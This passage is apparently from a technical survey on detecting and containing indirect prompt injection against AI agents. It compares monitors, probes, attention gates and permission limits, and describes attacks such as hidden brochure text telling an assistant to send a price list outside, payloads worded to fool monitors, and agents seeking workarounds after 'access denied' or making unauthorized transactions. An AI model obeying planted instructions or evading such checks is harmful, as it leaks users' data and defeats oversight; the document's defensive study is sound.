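Routed splitting processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768. The guard reads a long input once whole and once in parts, which accounts for about two readings. The rest probably comes from repeating the guard's instructions for each part. The delay can grow less than the token count because the parts can run in parallel. Attention also compares each token with all earlier ones, so reading a text in 128 parts takes about 1/128 as many comparisons as reading it whole.

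Splitting a document into parts that don't overlap can cut a payload in two. A 50-word payload in a random position has a 19% chance of crossing a boundary between 256-word parts. If each part repeats the last 64 words of the one before, every payload of up to 64 words appears complete in at least one part. A document of 32,768 words then needs 171 parts instead of 128. If each part has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the calculated chance of at least one false alarm in the document rises from 12% to 16%. This calculation assumes that errors in different parts are independent, but overlapping parts share text, so their errors will partly coincide.

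Overlap doesn't help when the harm is only clear when passages far apart are read together. One page of a brochure might define "the archive" as an outside address, and another might ask the reader's assistant to file the price list in the archive. Neither page looks dangerous alone. Splitting can also make harmless text look dangerous, such as when a part contains an attack quoted in a security manual but not the sentence that introduces it as an example.

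*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a fact-checking method that reads a document whole and also in 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, for at most 31 readings per claim. A monitor could do the same, but this would be only a partial remedy. In a document of 32,768 words, the smallest parts would still have 2,048 words, and Llama Guard 4 lost more than half of its recall at 1,024 words. Two sentences that are far apart would also appear together only in the largest parts, where dilution is worst.

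### Splitting with injection detectors

Splitting was less successful with detectors built for planted instructions. In an appendix to *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues split each document into parts of a fixed number of tokens and ran the detectors on every part. Smaller parts reduced misses but greatly increased false alarms, while larger parts did the reverse. No detector had an acceptable balance on these documents at any part size.

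The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues judged splitting mainly by F1 on a test set with many harmful inputs, while Liu and colleagues looked at false alarms and misses separately. By Liu and colleagues' standard, a guard that flags 45% of harmless long inputs would fail too.

The payloads also differed, with those in *LongPIBench* disguised as messages from an authority. Splitting the input helps if the monitor would recognize the payload when shown it separately from the rest of the input. Otherwise, splitting only gives the monitor more chances to flag something harmless.

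### Reading only what influenced the agent

A monitor can also avoid most of a long input by reading only the passages that led to an agent's next action. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, built such a monitor in April 2026. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent proposes an action, a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, reads the user's task, all the text the agent has retrieved and the action. The software measures how much attention the words of the action give to each token of the retrieved text.
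2. The software finds the three stretches of ten tokens that received the most attention. It keeps 150 tokens before each stretch and 50 after, so a payload is less likely to be cut in two. This leaves at most 630 tokens.
3. A small monitor model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, reads these passages with a summary of the task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. It gives a short reason and a verdict, and copies out any planted instruction it finds. The system can then stop the agent and warn the user.

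For example, one rule is that a request unrelated to the user's task counts as an injection, and another is that instructions the agent needs for the task do not. A team can change the rules without retraining the model, and the written reason helps a person check an alarm.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and on six sets of long documents. They also ran a version without the first two steps, in which the monitor read all the retrieved text. The table gives the success rates of two kinds of attack in four of these tests.

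| Test | No defence | Monitor reads everything | Monitor reads selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Code completion | 32–50% | 0–10% | 2–3% |
| Summaries of government reports | 86–89% | 0–6% | 0–6% |
| Questions about several documents | 13–34% | 2–5% | 0% |

Both versions stopped nearly all the attacks. Selecting passages helped a little in two of the four tests and made no difference in the other two. Most of the protection therefore came from giving the monitor the task, the action and the rules. Dilution doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for it at these lengths.

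The system rarely interfered with AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. GPT-4o-mini completed 71% of them with the system and 73% without it. With six other target models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time and the share of completed tasks fell by up to four percentage points. All seven models were small or already old by 2026.

Each check took about eight seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Checking 30 actions would take about four minutes, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords. The selection step still has to read everything the agent has retrieved, so for long jobs they suggest limiting it to the most recent texts. The monitor would then miss an instruction that the agent read early and acted on late.

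On the code completion task, they also tried attacks adapted to the monitor. An automated attacker that reworded the payload using feedback from both the target and the monitor succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases, compared with 55% to 60% without the defence. Payloads with added text meant to mislead the monitor, such as a claim that someone had already checked the content, succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases.

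In one hard case from another test, AgentDyn, the monitor mistook a harmless email for an injection. The user had asked the agent to buy a set of pencils. The retrieved text included an email in which an acquaintance named Alice asked the user to buy a light bulb and supplied her own account password. Many people would also find such an email suspicious, and no one can tell from the text alone whether Alice really sent it.

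To prevent such alarms when agents use tools, the monitor treats content from any source named in the user's task as harmless. This rule could create a serious gap. If a purchasing manager asks for a summary of a supplier's brochure, the monitor could treat an instruction hidden in the brochure as harmless. A team that uses this approach should drop the rule for any source that outsiders can write to.

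### Judging each sentence in context

*Context-aware detection*, or CAD, tries to keep the context that splitting loses. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, published in August, judge one sentence at a time but take account of the user's request and the surrounding text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If E is the embedding, the detector calculates two things for each sentence:

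- E(sentence)
- E(request and full text) − E(request and text without the sentence)

The second shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole document. A small classifier uses both to decide whether the sentence is malicious, and the software removes any sentence the classifier flags before the agent reads the rest. A false alarm therefore removes only one sentence instead of blocking the whole document.

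The main tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. In the adaptive attack, another model reworded the payload over six rounds, based on whether each attempt had worked against the defended agent.

| Test | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, CAD | 58% | 0% | 8% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 47% | 50% | 35% |
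| AgentDyn, CAD | 37% | 4% | 9% |

These figures aren't comparable with AgentWatcher's. The same type of fixed attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 60% of cases in these tests and 22% in those by Wang and colleagues. This is probably partly because the two teams used different selections of AgentDojo's tasks.

Including the surrounding text in the calculation mainly kept the detector from deleting harmless sentences. When the researchers left it out, the detector deleted so much that the agent completed only 17% of the AgentDyn tasks instead of 37%. Attacks also became slightly less successful. On the simpler AgentDojo tasks, the surrounding text made little difference.

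Training the classifier on reworded attacks made it stricter. One version trained this way stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but the agent then completed only 42% of its tasks. The detector also can't remove an instruction inside a useful sentence without removing the whole sentence.

CAD added about 5% to the running time on AgentDyn and nothing on AgentDojo, but it may add more on long documents because the detector has to embed the whole text again for every sentence it leaves out. For a document of 1,000 sentences with 20 tokens each, it would have to process about 20 million tokens. Removing one sentence from a very long text would also probably change the embedding very little, so dilution would again be a problem. The method is better suited to the short tool outputs on which the researchers tested it.

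### Choosing how to scan

The right method depends on how long the inputs are, how much harm a false alarm does and how much computing power the team has.

| Situation | What to scan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's recall holds up at the lengths the product receives | The whole input | One reading |
| Recall falls with length, and a second check can review alarms | The whole input, then parts of about 512 words | Up to three times the tokens, and many alarms to review |
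| Recall falls with length, and each alarm stops someone's work | The whole input, with a monitor that copes better with length | A larger or newly trained monitor |
| An agent takes a few risky actions in a long job | Passages that influenced the action, just before it happens | About eight seconds per check |
| An agent reads many short tool outputs | Each sentence, with its context | Some useful sentences lost |

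The first row depends on the monitor. Inputs to Llama Guard 4 need splitting well before 1,000 words, while PolyGuard can read about 4,000 words whole. For most teams, 512-word parts are a better starting point than 256-word parts, because LongGuard's F1 scores were almost the same with both sizes and its false alarm rate at the greatest length was ten points lower with 512-word parts. A team that runs an open model and lacks the resources to split inputs could instead sharpen the guard's attention, as described under "Detecting injections from attention and internal activations".

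A second check can make splitting practical, because a slower, more accurate monitor then has to read only the parts that the first monitor flagged. If the first monitor flags one part in each of 35% of long harmless documents, and the second clears 95% of those parts, the final false alarm rate is just under 2%. The second monitor will also clear some real payloads. If the first catches 79% of payloads and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 71%, still more than twice the 29% that LongGuard's guards caught by reading the longest inputs whole.

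## Detecting injections from attention and internal activations

A team that runs the target model on its own hardware can observe the model's computation as well as its inputs and outputs. A planted instruction can change an agent's actions only if information from it reaches the agent's next step, and in most language models it travels there through attention. The target's attention weights and its *activations*, the vectors it computes for each token, may therefore reveal a payload that a separate monitor missed.

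### Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, built an early detector of this kind. They noticed that just before a model answers, certain attention heads concentrate on the user's instruction. When the data contains an injection, these heads shift towards the injected instruction, which the researchers call the distraction effect. For each head, their published software calculates

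focus = attention to the user's request / (attention to the request + attention to the data)

The detector averages this over selected heads and flags the input if the average, the *focus score*, is low. The paper's formula leaves out the division. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the purchasing manager's request, 20% to the brochure, and the rest to formatting tokens. Its focus is 0.6. If the white sentence changes the first two shares to 10% and 40%, the focus falls to 0.2.

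To select the heads, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and added a crude injection to a copy of each. They kept a head only if its average attention to the request on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the injected ones plus four standard deviations. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly three, passed.

*AUROC* is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On two sets of mostly short prompts, Attention Tracker had an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00 with five small models.

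In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, it did worse on the long documents of *LongPIBench*, missing 0% to 21% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 23% to 43%. This may be because a long document takes attention away from the request even when it contains no injection. *AttnTrace* (2025) proposes giving the detector only the three passages that most influenced the model's answer.

### Why the signal changes in agents

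Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker in October 2026 on the kind of text that agents read. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They also built a variant, AttnDA, which gives every head its own weight, roughly

weight = (average focus under attack − average focus on clean data) / (sum of the two variances)

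and adds up each head's focus multiplied by its weight. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means that the detector was set up on random sentences like those of Hung and colleagues, and "matching" means training examples from the same test set.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matching | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
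| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and Slack tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was barely better than guessing, and giving it matching examples hardly helped. The weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B suggest a reason. On the AgentDojo tasks, 42% of that model's heads attended relatively *more* to the user's request during an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads, while AttnDA gives them a positive weight.

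AttnDA still needs training examples from the kind of agent it will be used on. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three test sets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. A classifier that used activations instead of attention did even worse, averaging 0.58 when trained on one test set and tested on another. The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, and the 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

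Memory is another obstacle with long inputs. Storing the complete attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens. The maps grow with the square of the length, so at 32,768 tokens they would need about 2,000 gigabytes. Both detectors use only the last token's attention, so better software could avoid most of this memory use, but Kawasaki and Lee didn't build it.

### Recognizing an injection and being influenced by it

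Detectors that read a model's internals don't all measure the same thing. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared five of them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 prompts with an injection and 1,000 harmless ones. According to GPT-5.6-luna, which served as the judge, Qwen carried out the injected instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

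The detectors read different signals:

- Attention Tracker reads how attention divides between the request and the outside text.
- The exposure probe reads activations just before the answer. Its developers trained it to recognize whether the latest tool output contained an injection.
- The role probe, adapted from the work of Ye and colleagues, measures how much the outside text registers internally as a system instruction.
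- PIShield reads the activations of the prompt's last token and learns from clean and injected prompts.
- The Jacobian lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and the researchers looked for words related to attacks.

| AUROC | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
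| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that these methods pick up the model's recognition of an attack, which is strongest when the injection is blatant and easy to reject. Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting attacks that worked, perhaps because they measure how much the outside text influences the answer.

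A model can recognize the risk of an injection and still not defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

The *LongPIBench* results fit this distinction. Llama 3.1 8B followed most of the payloads in those documents, and PIShield missed far more of them than Attention Tracker. But part of that difference arises because Attention Tracker also readily flags harmless documents.

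Attacks that worked may also have differed from the others in wording or length. The researchers had replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with successful rewrites, all made using the same method. Also, most real agents don't receive prompts that label the boundary between the task and the outside content so clearly.

An AUROC of 0.95 may also be less useful than it sounds. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about three quarters of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about half at 1%.

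A payload that the target model ignores leaves little trace in the model's attention. A team that relied on Attention Tracker alone might therefore miss an attacker's failed attempts and notice the attack only when one worked. PIShield could give an earlier warning, and the two seem complementary, but Gupta and Tembey didn't test them together.

### Activation probes at Google

Google DeepMind has deployed activation probes in Gemini products, based on its own research. These probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than planted instructions, but long inputs create the same problem in both cases. As described earlier, Kramár and colleagues mostly overcame this problem with a probe that uses only the highest-scoring ten-token window.

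Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A team that trains its own probe can therefore fix the problem more cheaply by changing how the probe combines tokens.

A probe takes very little extra computation because the target has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model classifying the same prompts. They also tried a *cascade*, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

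The probe was weaker against disguised requests. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The window solves dilution but doesn't help with requests the probe can't recognize.

### When a readable signal affects behaviour

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether changing the signal that a probe uses to tell data from instructions would stop an attack. The tests mainly used Qwen2.5-7B.

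The researchers first put the same command in prompts that asked the model either to execute it or to summarize it as a note, with and without quotation marks. A probe on the model's activations distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.92, even when quotation marks were paired with the opposite role from the one in its training data. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51, so the probe wasn't relying on those cues.

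Yu and colleagues next used *causal tracing*, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. They used 100 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They copied only the part of the state along the direction separating instructions from data.

| What they copied | Layers 8–16 | Layers 18–22 |
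|---|---|---|
| The part along the role direction | Tool choice never changed | Changed in 82–98% of pairs |
| Everything else | Not compared here | Changed in 4–7% of pairs |

The role could be read from earlier layers than those where copying it changed the choice of tool. However, the two requests in each pair needed different tools, and both were genuine instructions. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to obey a passage.

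Attacks on agents in AgentDojo's Slack tasks gave a more direct test. They succeeded 34.6% of the time, and shifting the model's state along the role direction made almost no difference. The rate fell to 21.2% when the state was shifted along a different direction, calculated from earlier Slack attacks by comparing runs in which the agent obeyed with runs in which it resisted.

The effect also depended on where the researchers made the change. In a separate set of 96 runs, attacks succeeded 84% of the time without a change, 83% when the researchers changed a random token, 31% when they changed the last token before the agent's action, and 28% when they changed the payload.

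These corrections didn't generalize well to other kinds of attack. A direction learned from one kind of tool output lowered the success rate of attacks through that output from 85% to 15%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack or stored memories. It was also less effective against obfuscated payloads. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed direction didn't help against attacks adapted to the defence, which succeeded 26% of the time before the correction and 27% after.

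A team can still use an accurate probe as an alarm and have ordinary software stop the agent. The probe's accuracy isn't evidence that editing the same signal would make the agent safe.

### Reducing attention to untrusted text

Another approach is to limit how much attention the target can give to outside text. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) did this with *attention gates*. The application labels each token as trusted, untrusted or formatting. Every head then multiplies its attention to each type by a learned number between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

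Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the manager's request and the white sentence in the brochure. If its gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. Other heads can still attend to the brochure, so the model can still summarize it.

The researchers trained only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared this method with SecAlign, which was used to train the MetaSecAlign model in *LongPIBench*. Their main test used attackers that learned by trial and error to reword payloads. The table gives the highest success rate any of these attackers achieved.

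| Target | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The low rates may partly reflect weak attackers. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from, and an attacker trained against SecAlign did better. In another test, an attacker with full access to the model's weights and a method developed specifically against the gates reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation as without the gates.

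On ordinary questions, the gated models scored close to the originals. The results for agents were mixed. In AgentDojo, the gates lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more tasks than before. In AgentDyn, however, the share of tasks it completed when it was not under attack fell from 34% to 18%. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions in outside content, and the gates probably made the agent ignore some of them.

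The gates also made the model less likely to report an attack. When Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarize emails and point out any injections, it flagged 11% of the injections without the gates and 3% with them. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates switched on, the model flagged 28%. A team that uses the full set of gates therefore needs a separate monitor to detect attempted attacks.

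### Sharpening a guard model's attention

Attention gates change the target, while *attention-head sharpening*, from *LongGuard*, changes the guard model so that a payload stands out more from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues took the heads that most consistently favour harmful passages over filler and divided their attention scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before converting the scores into weights.

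In the earlier example of dilution, a 50-token payload scored 3 points above the filler and got 3% of the attention in a 32,000-token input. A temperature of 0.5 doubles its lead to 6 points, so its share becomes

50 × e<sup>6</sup> / (50 × e<sup>6</sup> + 31,950) ≈ 39%

Sharpening works without knowing where the payload is, as long as the payload scores higher than the filler in the selected heads. A harmless phrase that scores equally high gets the same boost, so sharpening can also cause false alarms.

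Chen and colleagues chose the temperature and number of heads based on the input's length, as they had with the size of the parts when splitting inputs. The table shows the average gain, in points, across five tests.

| Guard model | Sharpening | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 28.1 | 40.0 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 26.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11.5 | 26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 6.2 | 22.7 |
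| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | 12.6 | 21.8 |

Two of the five tests contained only attacks and measured recall, so false alarms didn't affect their scores. On the other three, which used F1, sharpening raised the score by an average of 15.5 points and splitting by 22.1. Sharpening also helped when the filler was conversations, program code or Chinese text, but again less than splitting did.

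Sharpening has the advantage of using about as much compute as the unmodified guard, according to Chen and colleagues. But their procedure appears to read an input a second time when the first verdict is "safe", so a team should measure the compute used on its own traffic. Like splitting, sharpening adds little to a guard that already handles long inputs well.

### Access to the model and attackers who adapt

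All these methods need access to a model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models generally don't provide. A team using such a service can run a smaller open model on the same input and read that model's attention instead, as AgentWatcher does to select passages. But this shows what would influence the smaller model, so it might miss a payload that works only on the commercial one.

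An attacker may also optimize a payload to evade the detector. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found that as they optimized attacks against models trained to resist injections, the model's attention moved progressively from the user's instruction to the injected one. Attention Tracker checks for this shift, so it might detect stronger attacks of this kind more easily.

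An attacker who could see the detector's score might find a payload that changes the agent's action while keeping the score normal. The October 2026 comparisons don't show how hard that would be, because Gupta and Tembey's attackers never saw the detectors' scores and Kawasaki and Lee used existing attacks. Before relying on such a detector, a team would need to set the threshold using long, harmless tool outputs from the team's own agent, then test the detector against attackers who can see its scores.

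## Limiting what an undetected instruction can do

The newest models follow few planted instructions, but a persistent attacker can still find some that work. The security company Gray Swan measures how vulnerable models are with about 1,800 attacks from its public competitions. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one of the competitions.

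Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 estimates how often at least one of 15 injection attempts succeeds. The rate is 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant non-Anthropic model in that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on and the Claude models without their specific protections against injection.

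Newer versions of both models are already out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But a newer version isn't always more resistant to every kind of attack. OpenAI saw that GPT-6.2 was somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the models in response (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

### Attackers who adapt

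To measure the risk from a persistent attacker, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attack tool that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. The table shows how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without and with Anthropic's safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that check tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

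| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.6% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than reality, since real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually can't practise on the exact system. The browser test was easier for the defence because its attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus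 4.7.

All the stronger attacker's successes came when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier suspects cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 never obeyed the payload in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. That doesn't show it would have resisted in the other requests, because the classifier didn't hand those over at random. Users get the combined system, so the combined rate is the relevant one.

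Human testers can also miss attacks that software finds. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for people.

*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks could also bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin et al., 2026) tested eight defences, including DataFilter, PromptGuard and Attention Tracker, against an attacker that rewrote its payload in response to the defence. The attacker got past many of them, and defences that worked on one kind of task often failed on others.

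### Stopping the action instead of finding the payload

Some defences work even if nobody notices the payload, because they restrict what the agent can do. In the brochure example from the beginning, the purchasing manager asked only for a summary, but the sentence in white text told the assistant to describe the supplier as pre-approved and send the company's price list to an outside address. Suppose every monitor has missed that sentence and the model is willing to obey it.

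| Defence | Where the instruction to send the price list stops | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the plan before reading the brochure | The plan has no step for sending email | The user's own request involves sending something |
| Tracking where data came from | Software blocks the price list from going to an outside address | The price list has the wrong label |
| Giving the agent few permissions | The agent has no email tool, or can't open the price list | Another tool can also send data out |
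| Asking a person to confirm | The manager rejects an email nobody asked for | The request looks routine |

None of these defences removes the words "pre-approved" from the summary.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

In a system that fixes its plan in advance, one model sees the manager's request but not the brochure. It writes the steps: open the file, summarize it and show the summary. A second model reads the brochure but has no tools, so it can only return text. The sentence in white text can change what the second model returns but can't add a step to the plan.

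This isn't enough if the request itself requires sending an email. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to compare the brochure with the company's price list and send the comparison to the contact named in the brochure. The plan legitimately includes opening the price list and sending an email. The white sentence could replace the contact's address with the attacker's, and the assistant would send company prices to the attacker while following the plan exactly.

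*Information-flow control* addresses this by having software record the sources of every piece of data. Anything computed from several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them. The comparison comes from both the brochure and the price list, so it is as confidential as the price list. Before sending the email, the software checks two things:

- whether the recipient may see every source of the message
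- whether the address came from somewhere trusted, such as the manager or the company's address book

The email fails both checks. It would still fail the confidentiality check if the address were the supplier's real one, because the manager has asked for something that company policy doesn't allow. In that case, the software can ask for an exception. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, combines a plan written in advance with this kind of tracking.

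The checks work only if the labels are right. If nobody has marked the price list as confidential, the software won't keep it inside the company. Labels also spread to anything derived from labeled data. After a few steps, most of what an agent is working on may come partly from an untrusted source, and a strict rule would then block much of its ordinary work.

An agent with a fixed plan also can't do jobs where the user wants it to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a README. The attention gates that Shilov and colleagues tested lowered an agent's completion rate on such jobs too. An agent that can revise its plan after reading can do these jobs, but the payload may then influence the revised plan.

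### Giving the agent only the permissions it needs

The simplest version of *least privilege* is to give the summarizing assistant access to the brochure and nothing else. The model may still try to obey the white sentence, but it can't access the price list or send it to anyone.

Permissions can also change during a job. In the home-built system that Saxton tested with a fake council page, only one part may read web pages, and its tools can't change anything. A small program also runs before every tool call. Once the web-reading part has read a page, the program cancels any later call that would write a file, send a message or run a command, regardless of what the model thinks of the page.

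Saxton tests this rule by replaying recorded tool calls, and repeats the test after every settings change because several settings files can affect the rule. Each tool call takes slightly longer, since the program has to start each time. The larger drawback is that an agent that has read a supplier's website can't email the supplier in the same run, so another part of the system or a person has to send the email.

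Under this arrangement, if the part that reads pages passes a summary to another part that can send email, the summary may contain the planted instruction, so the rule should treat the summary as untrusted too. Even a tool that only reads can leak data if it can open any web address, because the address can contain the data. A company can prevent this by allowing only addresses on an approved list.

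It also isn't safe to assume that an agent will give up when one tool is blocked. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes and none involved an attacker. But an agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its job might be just as persistent, so the restriction has to cover every tool that could achieve the same result.

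As Saxton points out, a rule in the system prompt isn't a substitute for such restrictions, because the attacker's text may override it.

### When asking a person helps

Confirmation works well when the action is obviously unrelated to the task. If the assistant asks to email a price list while summarizing a brochure, the manager can refuse without knowing anything about prompt injection.

OpenAI measured the effect of a policy on when the model should stop and ask for approval. Its tests used realistic office software, with ambiguous requests and files that were easy to confuse. OpenAI did not specifically test planted instructions.

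| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | With policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions but fewer than half of its data leaks, and made no clear difference to Astra's leaks. The model itself has to recognize that an action needs approval, which may be harder for sharing a file than for buying something. For the most serious actions, it is safer to have ordinary software require confirmation every time.

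A person can also approve the wrong action because the rendered document still hides the instruction that prompted it. Suppose the assistant asks, "Send the current price list to the supplier's registration office?" The manager is unsure and opens the brochure to check. The white sentence is still invisible, so the brochure looks harmless. The manager may then feel more confident that the request is part of some normal procedure, even though the check provided no new information.

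The confirmation screen should therefore show what the manager can't see in the PDF reader. Software, not the model, should fill in the exact recipient and the files to be sent. The screen should also show the passage that led to the action, taken from the text the model received, and note that it isn't visible on the page. AgentWatcher's attention-based selection could help find that passage. The screen should label any invisible characters, which would otherwise stay hidden there too.

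Even a good approval screen won't help if the product doesn't use it. In the Trail of Bits demonstration with a resized image, the connection to Zapier approved every action automatically. But if people are asked for approval too often, they may start clicking "yes" without reading. A team can avoid some of these requests by using permissions to block actions the task never needs, and asking for confirmation only when an action is sometimes legitimate.

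### Payloads that only change the answer

The manager's summary may still describe the supplier as pre-approved. The assistant is supposed to write summaries, so a false claim in one breaks no permission and triggers no confirmation. Saxton planted an instruction of this kind, to report a free bin subscription. The restrictions on tools would not have helped if the model had obeyed it.

Geng and colleagues found that many defences fail when the attacker wants the model to do the user's task but with a different result. For example, if the user asks a question about a document, the attacker can plant a false answer. The payload then doesn't need an instruction, and the problem becomes ordinary disinformation. Some of the goals in their tests also required only text, such as an advertisement or a false notice that the user's subscription had expired.

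Tracking sources can help a little here. The summary could attribute the claim to page 14 of the supplier's own brochure, which would give the manager a reason to doubt it. Removing text that people can't see would eliminate this sentence, but not a lie in the visible text.

For important facts, the assistant should consult a source that the supplier can't edit. The company presumably keeps its own list of approved suppliers, and nothing in a brochure should override it. In Zscaler's tests with a fake DeBank site, no model treated the fake site as official when it also had the real one for comparison. Ratings are harder to protect because there may be no independent record of how good a CV or a scientific paper is. A person who relies on an AI's rating has to read the document too, or at least compare the rating with one made from a cleaned copy.

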